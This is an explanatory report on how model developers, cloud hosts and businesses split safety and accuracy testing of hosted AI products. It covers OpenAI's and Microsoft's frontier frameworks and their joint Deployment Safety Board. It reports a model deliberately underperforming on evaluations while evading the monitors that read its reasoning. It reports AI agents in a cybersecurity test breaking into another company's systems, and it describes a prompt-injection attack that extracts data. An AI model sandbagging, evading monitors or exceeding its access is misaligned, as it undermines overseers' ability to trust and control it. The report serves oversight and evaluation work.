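# How Cloud Hosts and Model Developers Divide the Evaluation of Deployed AI Products

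## The companies behind a hosted AI product and what each can test

A hosted AI product is an application whose answers come from a large language model running in a cloud company's data centres. Most companies that build these products rent the model, pay by the amount of text that goes in and out, and build their own website or app around it. This arrangement involves three roles. The *model developer* trains the model, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and Anthropic does with Claude. The *cloud host* offers customers another company's model through its cloud platform, as Microsoft does with Microsoft Foundry and Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), does with Amazon Bedrock. The *product maker* builds the application that people use. One company can have more than one role.

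For example, a bank may want an assistant to answer customers' questions about fees, cards and complaints. The bank puts its policy documents into a searchable store. When a customer types a question, the bank's software finds the passages that best match it and sends them with the question to the hosted model, which uses them to write a reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The bank is the product maker, and every reply depends on its work and that of the developer and the host.

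*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that no company in the chain behind an AI product has a complete picture of its risks. Developers know their models' limits and the failure modes already found, but not what customers will do with the models. Firms that use AI, such as banks, understand the use and its risks best, but may not know about failure modes that a supplier has already identified. Suppliers often keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may also not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when one company's technology is combined with another's. Microsoft, itself a supplier, paid for the research, but the paper's conclusion that regulation should cover suppliers as well as the firms using AI does little to favour suppliers.

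### Model, platform and application

A tester can evaluate the bank's assistant at three layers. The model layer consists of the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and any tendency to refuse requests that the developer trained into them. The hosting platform consists of the servers, the serving software that loads the model and generates text, and any filters the host adds. The application is everything the bank built, including the document store, its search, and the standing instructions sent with each question.

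The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model or product fail. It lists red teaming separately for the model, the platform and the application. It also proposes that each component have exactly one accountable party.

CoSAI illustrates the rule with a failure that the bank could easily suffer. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in the text that goes to the model, and the model follows them instead of its owner's. In CoSAI's example, such an attack gets past a chatbot's protections and extracts personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model developer accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses, and the cloud platform for isolating customers' processes to contain the damage.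 The application developer is accountable for the input checks and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data, and the organisation deploying the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach. In the bank's case, the same company fills the last two roles. CoSAI expects that without such a division, the model developer would blame the configuration, the cloud provider would blame the customer, and the application team would blame the model's limits.

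Microsoft divides the layers differently, into platform, application and usage. Its platform layer includes both the infrastructure and the model's weights. That may be enough detail for a customer who deals only with Microsoft, but it doesn't show where the developer's part ends and the host's begins, which varies between hosting arrangements.

### Who runs the model and who sells it

In the simplest arrangement, the host runs the weights and sells the model as its own product. Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to Foundry this way in September 2026. According to Microsoft's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI does the "model-level work" on alignment and safety, Microsoft adds its own identity controls, content filtering, evaluation tools and monitoring, and each customer is responsible for choosing controls that fit its use. GPT-6 Astra is a *host-sold model*, a third-party model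 that the host sells under its own product terms. A *partner model* is listed in the same catalogue but stays under its developer's terms.

AWS also offers GPT-6 Astra. The model became generally available on Amazon Bedrock on 8 September and runs on Amazon's own inference engine (software for running trained models), according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The model therefore has two hosts with separate serving software, in addition to OpenAI's own service, and a test result from one of the three may not hold for the others.

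A bank would find Claude in the same Foundry catalogue and pay for it on the same bill, but Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the inference, processes the data and guarantees the level of service. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two versions, one hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and one on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Some models, including Claude Fable 5.2, are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Where both versions exist, the customer picks one from a menu of model versions. Code execution, file handling and the newer web search tools work on Anthropic's infrastructure but return an error on Azure, so an application that passed its tests on one can break on the other.

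AWS sells Claude in both ways. According to AWS, it operates the stack on Bedrock, while Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, which falls outside AWS's certifications and audit reports and leaves customers to do their own due diligence. The difference can matter to banks. InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner on Reddit who said that a client, a big Dutch bank, forbids the use of Claude through Foundry because of how the arrangement handles data. This is a single anonymous account, but AWS also recognises the concern and directs customers who need it to be the only data processor to Bedrock.

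When a model's weights are openly published, the host needs no running service from the developer. For example, Bedrock serves two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* shows, and Microsoft also lists them. A Foundry customer can also run a model from Hugging Face, a public library of models, on rented virtual machines, but Microsoft then leaves it to the customer to connect the content filters. Developers have the least control when weights are open. Partnership on AI notes in *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that a developer who has released weights openly effectively cannot shut down the systems that others build on them.

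A host can also build its own product on another company's model. Microsoft announced in *Available today* that it had put GPT-6 Astra into its Copilot assistant, which makes Microsoft both the host and the product maker. The companies' roles can differ by model, even within Microsoft's own products. Microsoft offers certain preview models from Anthropic there under Anthropic's commercial terms, and Anthropic stores customer data as an independent processor.

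A bank that bought Copilot and built nothing would have much less to test. CoSAI assigns the buyer of a finished application no task at the model layer, whereas it makes the customer of a platform such as Foundry or Bedrock responsible for evaluating the model and choosing its vendor. Finished products also give the customer less to inspect, but Microsoft recommends starting with them, partly because they require the least responsibility and expertise from the customer.

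### Safety tests and accuracy tests

*Safety evaluation* tests for dangerous capabilities, harmful outputs and resistance to misuse. *Accuracy evaluation* tests whether outputs are true, or faithful to the sources supplied. A product can pass one and fail the other. For example, a bank's assistant that refuses every request for attack code may still misquote the overdraft fee. *Safeguards* are the filters, refusals, access limits and monitoring that reduce harm from a model in use. They complicate safety evaluation because attacking the bare model tests something different from attacking it with its safeguards switched on.

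Partnership on AI expects even the developers of narrow, specialised models to test for harmful outputs and foreseeable misuse before release, and to publish their methods, results and limitations. Developers of large models usually publish this information in a *system card*, a report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Hosts rely on these reports. Amazon, for example, refers readers of *GPT-6 Astra*, its AWS catalogue page for that model, to OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub for more information.

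In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why it is hard for the developer to test accuracy for everyone as well. A bank can test a credit-scoring model by holding back some past loans, having the model predict which borrowers repaid, and counting the errors. The test has a clear target, it covers the inputs the model will receive, and another evaluator can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single task, so developers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues find the link between those abilities and performance on a particular job "often quite tenuous".

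OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. These scores are evidence of great ability, but the bank cannot tell from them how often the model would answer questions about the bank's fee schedule incorrectly. Nobody can calculate that error rate without the schedule. Partnership on AI therefore leaves the evaluation of specific uses to the companies that build applications.

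### What each company can see

The developer has the model's weights, its training records, and the results of failed attempts and earlier versions. It can test the model before any safeguards are added. How much it can observe after release depends on the hosting arrangement. When a developer delivers a model to Bedrock, Amazon copies the software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore sees neither logs nor customers' prompts, according to AWS's *Data protection*. A few models are exceptions, and AWS's *Data retention* requires customers who use them to accept data sharing. With Claude on Foundry, Anthropic runs the service and can observe much of what AWS can observe on Bedrock.

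Whoever runs the serving software knows its version, settings and error rates, and may see the traffic. CoSAI treats serving as a separate role from training the model and providing the infrastructure. The duties it lists for that role mostly concern security: controlling access, isolating the model while it runs, checking that nobody has tampered with its files, watching outputs for leaks, and simulating attacks. The list does not include comparing the served model's answers with the developer's. That looks like a gap, since a fault in the serving software can spoil the answers even when the files are intact.

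Only the bank can see the questions its customers actually ask, the correct answers, and the complaints. It cannot see the model's weights or, in most arrangements, the serving software, so it can report a problem but needs the other two companies to trace the cause. For example, when a Claude request on Foundry goes wrong, Anthropic asks Foundry customers for two identifiers, one for its own systems and one for Azure's, so that support staff can follow the request across both companies.

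### Four failures in the bank's assistant

| Failure | Model developer | Cloud host | The bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability: the model can write working attacks on software | Can find it before release | Can find it if it runs its own tests | Learns of it from the system card |
| Serving bug: the software drops part of a long input | Can find it by comparing the hosted copy with its own | Can find it and trace the cause | Can notice worse answers |
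| Unsupported answer: the reply adds a claim that no passage contains | Can measure the general tendency | Can supply tools for checking | Can find it |
| Outdated document: the reply repeats an old fee | Cannot find it | Cannot find it | Can find it |

Testing for the dangerous capability requires specialists and, ideally, a model without safeguards. A developer has both, and a host with early access can repeat the tests. A bank rarely has either, but it can limit the damage by restricting what the assistant connects to. That is a decision about the application, so the bank doesn't need to know how the model works.

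Suppose the serving bug is that the software silently cuts long inputs short, so the model receives the fee schedule without the page of exceptions. The developer's published results remain correct for the model it tested. If the bank runs a fixed set of questions with known answers every week, it will see the score drop, but the cause could be the model, the serving software or the bank's own search. On Bedrock, AWS is the company that can check the serving software. For Claude on Foundry, it is Anthropic, even though Microsoft bills the bank. A bank that runs open weights on rented machines has to do more of the checking itself.

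Now suppose the bank's fee schedule sets the charge for cash withdrawals abroad at 2%, and the assistant adds that students pay nothing. If none of the passages supplied to the assistant mentions students, the answer fails on *groundedness*, the degree to which the supplied source text supports the claims in an answer. Microsoft advertises continuous evaluations in Foundry that can block a reply before it reaches the user, and such a tool might catch the invented waiver. But the bank, as the customer, has to define a good reply, and only the bank can assemble the questions and passages that would show how often its assistant invents waivers.

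The outdated document is the hardest of the four to catch with software. The bank raised the charge from 1.5% to 2% in March but left the old schedule in the store. The search returns the old schedule, and the model repeats the 1.5% charge. The model and the platform both work as designed, and the reply gets the top score for groundedness because the retrieved passage supports every word. Only someone at the bank who knows which schedule is in force can tell that the answer is wrong.

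## Tests by the developer and the host before a model is offered

A bank can replace an outdated fee schedule after its assistant goes live and refund the customer. But if a model can write working attacks on software, an attacker may use it before anyone notices, so someone has to test for that ability before customers can rent the model. The developer does most of this testing. The host may repeat some of it, but Microsoft says it has evaluated only the models it sells itself, which are a small part of its catalogue.

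### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests new models for extreme dangers. It tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI chose them because they could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that insults customers or misquotes fees does far less harm than that, and OpenAI deals with lesser harms through other tests.

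Each ability has two *capability thresholds*, High and Critical, that trigger further review or safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

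OpenAI starts with automated evaluations and, for each one, sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. The testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could. They use its highest settings, the best available tools and, where necessary, a special version that rarely refuses, because a refusal could hide an ability that someone else later unlocks. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because better techniques may reveal more.

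The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a report on safeguards that lists how the harm could happen, the protection against each possibility, and how well each protection works. It then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and may reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable ones are available.

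*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary, objected that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse. The objection is fair, because OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its own employees apply that test to models the company wants to release.

OpenAI first applied the top threshold in practice to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might have encountered the benchmark's vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on this test than its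 predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tried the model against a hardened browser and operating system. It produced a chain of exploits that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. It kept one large training run paused until 28 August. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical and the safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later.

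This episode partly supports the framework. OpenAI slowed down in response to its own test results, and says the security work was costly. However, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified what safeguards at that level must achieve, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got there. On 18 August, OpenAI was still planning that update, although Astra may already have reached the Critical level, so it worked out how much protection such a model needs while Astra was waiting for release.

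### The governance framework and the missing host

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how the company meets new laws on advanced AI in California and the European Union. It sets a lower threshold for catastrophe, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also adds two risks: harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further measures reduce it. The company records its risk assessment in a formal report, publishes details in system cards, and decides at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

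The document names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible in the EU. It assigns no tasks to cloud hosts. OpenAI lists riskier integration of a model into its own systems as one reason to reassess it, but doesn't mention integration into Microsoft's or Amazon's systems.

The Preparedness Framework has a similar gap. It calls for a new review when deployment conditions change significantly, such as when OpenAI allows customers to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), releases the weights, or adds major features. Its examples don't include launching on another company's cloud. OpenAI may well count that as a significant change, but the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

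### What the system card passes on

A host's customers can read about these tests in the system card. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked ability and its reasons for release. For a model above the High threshold, it also promises to publish information on safeguards. It may redact details to protect safety or intellectual property.

Some of those results should hold wherever the model runs. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main tests with harmful requests use the model "without system-level safeguards". The tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, also run without those safeguards. The model should therefore refuse about as often on another host, if that host serves it faithfully.

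The other layers of protection don't come with the weights. OpenAI runs Astra with classifiers that detect harmful requests and answers, and with monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools. A host has to connect these systems or supply its own.

Two hosts can sell the same model and refer to the same system card, yet let through very different numbers of jailbreak attempts because their filters differ. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, about 85 of 1,000 such requests would get past the model's refusals. If one host's filter catches 90% of those and another's catches half, the first host lets through eight or nine and the second lets through more than 40. OpenAI made these requests deliberately hard, so the figures don't predict what happens in ordinary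 use.

The bank would probably care more about prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in outside content, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, so about two in a thousand still worked. The bank can't assume the same rate for its own assistant, because it reads different documents and connects to different systems.

A system card can also change after a host has begun selling the model. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. By then Astra had been generally available on Amazon Bedrock for two weeks, so a hospital could have chosen it based on the wrong scores.

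Anthropic's process resembles OpenAI's in outline, and OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The two companies differ more in what reaches a Foundry customer, because Anthropic operates Claude there and can keep its own safeguards around the model. According to Microsoft, Claude Fable 5 came to Foundry with extra classifiers that may refuse requests in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity, and customers don't pay for the input of a refused request. Anthropic alone decides who can use the restricted Claude Mythos models, and Microsoft refers those customers to Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic's tests therefore describe what the customer gets more closely than a developer's tests can when the host runs the model.

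### Which models Microsoft has evaluated

In its April 2026 documentation for Foundry's safety evaluation tools, Microsoft states that it has evaluated the models sold directly by Azure, based on its Responsible AI standards. All other models "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", including Anthropic's models and open models from Hugging Face. By this account, Microsoft has evaluated GPT-6 Astra but not Claude, even though the bank finds both in the same catalogue of more than 1,900 models. Microsoft has not evaluated most of the models in that catalogue.

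Anthropic has still tested Claude. Microsoft describes partner models as "typically validated by providers themselves", which is a reasonable basis for trust when the provider is a large developer with a published system card. But "typically" allows for exceptions, and any one of the hundreds of open models in the catalogue may have had little testing by anyone.

Microsoft's wording for the models it does evaluate has varied. In July 2025 it wrote that they had undergone "rigorous evaluation", and it still used that phrase on a catalogue page in June 2026, along with a promise of extensive performance benchmarking. In the overview for the older version of the Foundry portal, it uses the more modest phrase "internal review". On the 2026 pages, Microsoft names the standards behind the review but doesn't list the tests or the result a model needs to pass. More detail has to come from announcements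 of particular models.

The fullest description of such testing concerns DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. According to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, the model went through red teaming and safety evaluations, including automated assessments of its behaviour and extensive security reviews. When an updated R1 joined the models that Microsoft sells directly, Microsoft again mentioned assessments of behaviour and security reviews, but it called the security reviews automated and left red teaming out of the sentence. The review of the update may have been lighter, or only the wording may have changed.

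Security reviews and behaviour tests look for different problems. Microsoft scans high-visibility models for malware, hidden backdoors and signs of tampering, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. Such a scan can show that a file is dangerous to load, but not whether the model will explain how to make a weapon. Microsoft admits that no scan detects everything and, in *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry*, advises customers to judge a model's supplier as they would any software library's.

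A February 2025 post on Microsoft's security products is harder to reconcile with the current documentation. In it, Microsoft (2025) said R1 had received red teaming and safety evaluation comparable to other models in Foundry, which implies that Microsoft tested the whole catalogue. Microsoft may have changed its practice by April 2026, or the statement may have referred only to certain models. Either way, a customer can't rely on the post as evidence that Microsoft tested Claude.

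Microsoft said less about testing Grok, the model family from Elon Musk's company xAI, than about testing R1. *Azure AI Foundry Models* (Moneypenny, 2025) announced that Grok 3 and its smaller version would join the models Microsoft sells directly. Microsoft promised "Responsible AI standards" for that whole group, but the announcement describes no test of Grok. For R1, Microsoft at least described its test methods, although it gave no number of attacks and no failure rate.

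The bank would have trouble comparing hosts on this basis. For GPT-6 Astra, a customer of either Microsoft or Amazon starts from OpenAI's results. To find out what each host adds, the bank should ask Microsoft, Amazon and Google Cloud the same questions: which tests the host ran itself, on which copy of the model, whether the filters were on, and what result would have kept the model out of the catalogue.

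### Safety leaderboards

Microsoft publishes some scores on its safety leaderboards, which *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) introduced as a preview. The leaderboards rank models mainly by their results on HarmBench, a public benchmark of requests for harmful content on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical weapons, harassment and misinformation. The score is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that get the model to produce the harmful content, so a lower score is better. If testers send 200 requests and the model complies with 30, its rate is 15%.

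HarmBench divides its requests into standard harmful behaviour, harmful behaviour that depends on context, and copyright violations. Microsoft combines the results into one figure for the main ranking, which can hide large differences between the groups. If the groups count equally, a model with rates of 2%, 10% and 48% averages 20%, the same as a model that scores 20% in each group. The bank may much prefer the first model if the 48% comes from reproducing song lyrics. Microsoft also publishes a separate leaderboard for each group, which would show the difference.

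Two further leaderboards cover hate speech and dangerous knowledge rather than resistance to attack. The first uses ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements about 13 minority groups, including statements that contain no obvious slur. The second uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which tests knowledge of dangerous subjects in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A higher score on this benchmark means that the model has more dangerous knowledge, so a customer who takes the top model to be the safest is misreading the ranking, although a model with this knowledge may still refuse to share it.

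Liu acknowledges that no single open benchmark can represent all of model safety, that many are saturated (the best models score so well that the test no longer separates them), and that some poorly define the risk they measure. HarmBench is also public, so a developer can train a model to refuse requests very similar to those in the test. The leaderboards can help rule out a model that does badly, but they don't show what Microsoft found in its own review of the models it sells.

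### Microsoft's framework for the most capable models

Microsoft has much more detailed rules for extreme risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, covers five model abilities: helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks, working autonomously on expert tasks, escaping human control, and manipulating people at scale.

The first step is to screen the model with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, advanced programming, planning and tool use, on the assumption that a model needs these skills before it can do anything on the list of dangerous capabilities. Microsoft screens a model several times during training, again before deployment, and then at least every six months. It accepts a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every strong model passes gives no warning. Microsoft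 therefore has to replace its benchmarks often. For example, ARC-AGI-3 no longer qualifies once other leading models come close to GPT-6 Astra's score on it.

If a model shows advanced ability, Microsoft assesses it more deeply. Its testers, like OpenAI's, try to bring out everything the model can do. They may fine-tune it for the dangerous task being tested, connect it to tools, or set several copies to work together. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including open-weight models. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each ability.

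The ratings are qualitative. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model rated medium gives some help to an expert who is developing a known threat. A model rated high gives meaningful help to someone with only a general scientific education, or helps an expert create a new threat. A model rated critical makes a known threat much easier for someone with little skill to develop, or helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one. Microsoft has not yet set levels for loss of control or manipulation, so outsiders cannot tell what finding on either would be too serious.

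Microsoft can deploy a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft reviews the model further, strengthens its protections and rates it again. It can then deploy the model only if the new rating is low or medium. If it can't reduce a risk enough, Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment until methods improve. The executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. As with OpenAI, the company that wants to deploy the model also judges whether it is safe.

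These rules seem to apply to very few models from other developers. Microsoft twice describes the framework as one for its own, "first party", model development. It also writes that it screens "any model" covered by the rules for frontier models in the laws of the EU, California and New York, and on its own that phrase could include GPT-6 Astra. But Microsoft says separately that it screens other companies' models when it has substantially fine-tuned them, which it would hardly need to say if the framework already covered every powerful third-party model.

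Microsoft counts fine-tuning as substantial if it takes more than one third of the computation used to train the base model. If the developer hasn't disclosed that figure, Microsoft uses one third of 10^25 operations, the individual calculations that training requires. (The EU uses the same fraction to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties.)

Suppose Microsoft fine-tunes another company's model with 2.5 × 10^24 operations. If the developer has disclosed that training the base model took 6 × 10^24 operations, the limit is one third of that, or 2 × 10^24, and Microsoft has to screen the fine-tuned model. If the developer has disclosed nothing, the limit is one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and Microsoft doesn't have to screen it.

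The rule can also be stricter when the developer keeps the base model's compute secret. If the model took 10^26 operations to train, Microsoft could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 before the screening applied if the developer had disclosed the figure, but only a tenth of that if it had not.

Both limits are far above what most fine-tuning needs. If Microsoft used 10^21 operations to adapt the first model to customer service, that would be 0.05% of the limit. Computation is also a crude measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Microsoft recognises this elsewhere in the framework, where it sets no minimum amount of computation for repeating a deeper assessment. Once a model has had one, Microsoft repeats it if a change such as significant fine-tuning could affect a dangerous ability.

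The fine-tuning rule never applies to an unmodified model from another company, however capable the model is. One example is Astra, which OpenAI trained and Microsoft sells unmodified. Microsoft's critical level for cyberattacks includes meaningful help for a person with little skill to find and exploit major vulnerabilities. A model that can do such work without a person guiding each step would appear to qualify. If Microsoft had trained Astra, it would have had to rate the model, reduce the risk and put the case to its executives, but the rule requires none of this for a model Microsoft only sells. Microsoft's evaluation of the models it sells still applies, and the two companies have a joint Deployment Safety Board for certain OpenAI models, but Claude is covered by neither.

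### What customers can test for themselves

Microsoft tells customers to run their own safety evaluations whether or not it has evaluated the model, and Foundry includes a tool for this. The tool uses a version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to generate attacks on the customer's application. A second copy of GPT-4o labels the application's answers for hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content, for successful jailbreaks, and for copyrighted text. The customer gets a *defect rate*, the percentage of answers above a chosen severity limit.

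Microsoft checked the labels against those of human reviewers, using 500 short English texts and smaller sets of images for each type of harm. The two sets of labels agreed well on sexual and self-harm content and less well on violence and hate. Microsoft warns that the results may not apply to other languages or longer conversations, and recommends human review alongside the tool.

The bank could use this tool to find out whether someone can provoke its assistant into abusing a customer. But the tool doesn't measure whether the underlying model can write exploits or help with a biological weapon, so it can't replace the extreme-risk tests that Microsoft hasn't run on a partner model.

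### Whether the host should test again

The argument for relying on the developer is strongest for those extreme risks. OpenAI had experts, unreleased versions of Astra and a test model that rarely refuses. A host would need a similar model to do the same work, and each extra company that holds one increases the risk of theft. If Microsoft and Amazon both repeated a biology test on the same weights, they would probably learn little that OpenAI hadn't already found.

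The developer also has the best chance of catching a model that hides its abilities. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on evaluations on purpose, the model could evade the monitors that read its reasoning. A host that sees only the final answers would have even less evidence. This finding also makes the developer's own results less reliable, but a second test with poorer access would do little to fix that.

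When a host adds its own parts to a model, only the host can test the whole service before customers use it. Foundry and Bedrock put filters, search tools and other software around a model, and the combination may behave in ways the developer never saw. Microsoft's testers connect tools to a model when they assess it, on the assumption that tools can make it more dangerous. Microsoft says that model providers, including OpenAI, have no access to models hosted on Azure, so OpenAI can't easily check the combination after launch either.

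A second tester can also catch plain mistakes. The faulty HealthBench scores came from an error in OpenAI's setup, and a host that ran the same test correctly would have noticed the mismatch. Repeating a few of the developer's tests takes far less work than repeating them all.

Hosts also have reason to check OpenAI's judgement because OpenAI gains from releasing a model and decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Under its framework, OpenAI can relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. A host that relied entirely on OpenAI's judgement would also accept the lower standard.

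But Microsoft and Amazon earn money from the same models, so their tests would not be independent either. Outside evaluators would be better, though both companies' frameworks let the company decide when to involve them. If a host published its test results, customers could judge the work for themselves, but Microsoft's descriptions of its reviews are too brief for that.

The case for retesting is strongest for the complete service that a host builds around someone else's model. With Claude on Foundry, Anthropic runs both the model and its safeguards, so a separate Microsoft evaluation would add less, though it would still provide a second opinion from a company with somewhat different interests. An obscure open model from Hugging Face is the worst case because its maker may have done little testing, Microsoft has not evaluated it, and the customer has to connect the filters. A bank that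 chose such a model would have to do the safety testing itself or pay a specialist.

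## The joint Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the *Deployment Safety Board* (DSB) to jointly review certain OpenAI models before either company launched them. This gave Microsoft a say in the release itself, in addition to any review of its own. When two companies review a model separately, each may assume that the other has dealt with a problem, and a joint decision could prevent that. However, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public in India before the board had approved it, and former OpenAI leaders say that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, twice misinformed colleagues about the board's reviews. It is unclear whether the board still meets.

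### How the review works

The main public account of the board is *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, which Microsoft (2023) wrote for the British government. It dates from 26 October 2023, shortly before a summit on AI safety in Britain, and traces the board's processes back to 2021, well before any law required such a review.

Microsoft and OpenAI jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". This covers both OpenAI's launch of the model and Microsoft's use of it in a product, such as a search engine. Neither company stated the thresholds when it described the board. The thresholds probably differed at first from OpenAI's current High and Critical levels, because OpenAI was still drafting its policy on extreme risks in October 2023.

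Staff at both companies prepare files for the board that document how the companies identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The files include results from adversarial testing and outside evaluators "as appropriate". The staff work from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook for AI, and from OpenAI's experience with earlier models. The review is also meant to discover what the model can do, since a new model may have abilities that nobody planned. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

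The board approves the model, and Microsoft then reviews the finished product separately, testing the model inside it and checking that the filters and other protections work. If GPT-4 were used in a search engine, for example, the board might assess how much the model could help someone write malware. Microsoft's product reviewers would check whether the filters stop such answers and whether the search engine misquotes the pages it cites. Difficult decisions can go to Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

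### Members, votes and the power to block a release

Microsoft wrote only that the board reviews models. In *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, prepared for the same summit, OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", which suggests that it can also refuse approval. In describing the board, neither company named its members, said how many seats each side holds, or explained what happens when the two sides disagree.

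Suppose each company has three seats, and the members split three to three over a launch. If approval requires a majority, the tie stops the launch, so each company can veto the other. If the board only gives advice, or a chief executive can overrule it, the company that wants to launch can go ahead. OpenAI's wording fits the first arrangement better, but it doesn't rule out the second.

In August 2024, when the board's processes were about three years old, two members of the US Congress wrote to Altman about them (Warren and Trahan, 2024). They quoted a letter from the previous week in which OpenAI had told senators about the board's power of approval, and they asked what the threshold was and how the board made decisions. They also asked for a flowchart of OpenAI's review process, showing who could veto a launch and who could overrule a veto, and a list of every time an OpenAI product had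 bypassed safety protocols.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the roles of the company's internal bodies. In an update before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) also wrote that the committee of OpenAI directors that oversees safety can delay a release. Neither

company has given a similar description of the joint board's powers.

### The launch of Bing Chat

Bing Chat is an example of how the two companies divided the work. Microsoft opened this chatbot, part of its Bing search engine, to a limited group of users in February 2023. It ran partly on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

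By Microsoft's account, the two companies began by red teaming the model together. A team of experts from several fields then attacked the application in many rounds before the preview. Other testers used the chatbot as ordinary people might, to find failures that don't require an attack. Microsoft devised ways to measure jailbreaks, harmful content and answers that the sources didn't support, and it automated some of this measurement so it could repeat the tests whenever the product changed. It also released the chatbot in stages, filtered the answers and linked them to web pages.

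OpenAI warned Microsoft of the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The warning reportedly concerned inconsistencies in the model, and Microsoft went ahead with the launch.

It is unclear how this warning relates to the board's decision. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, later said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved the launch, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. If OpenAI had a vote in that body, its representatives approved a launch that others at OpenAI had warned against. They may have thought Microsoft's safeguards were good enough, or they may never have received the warning.

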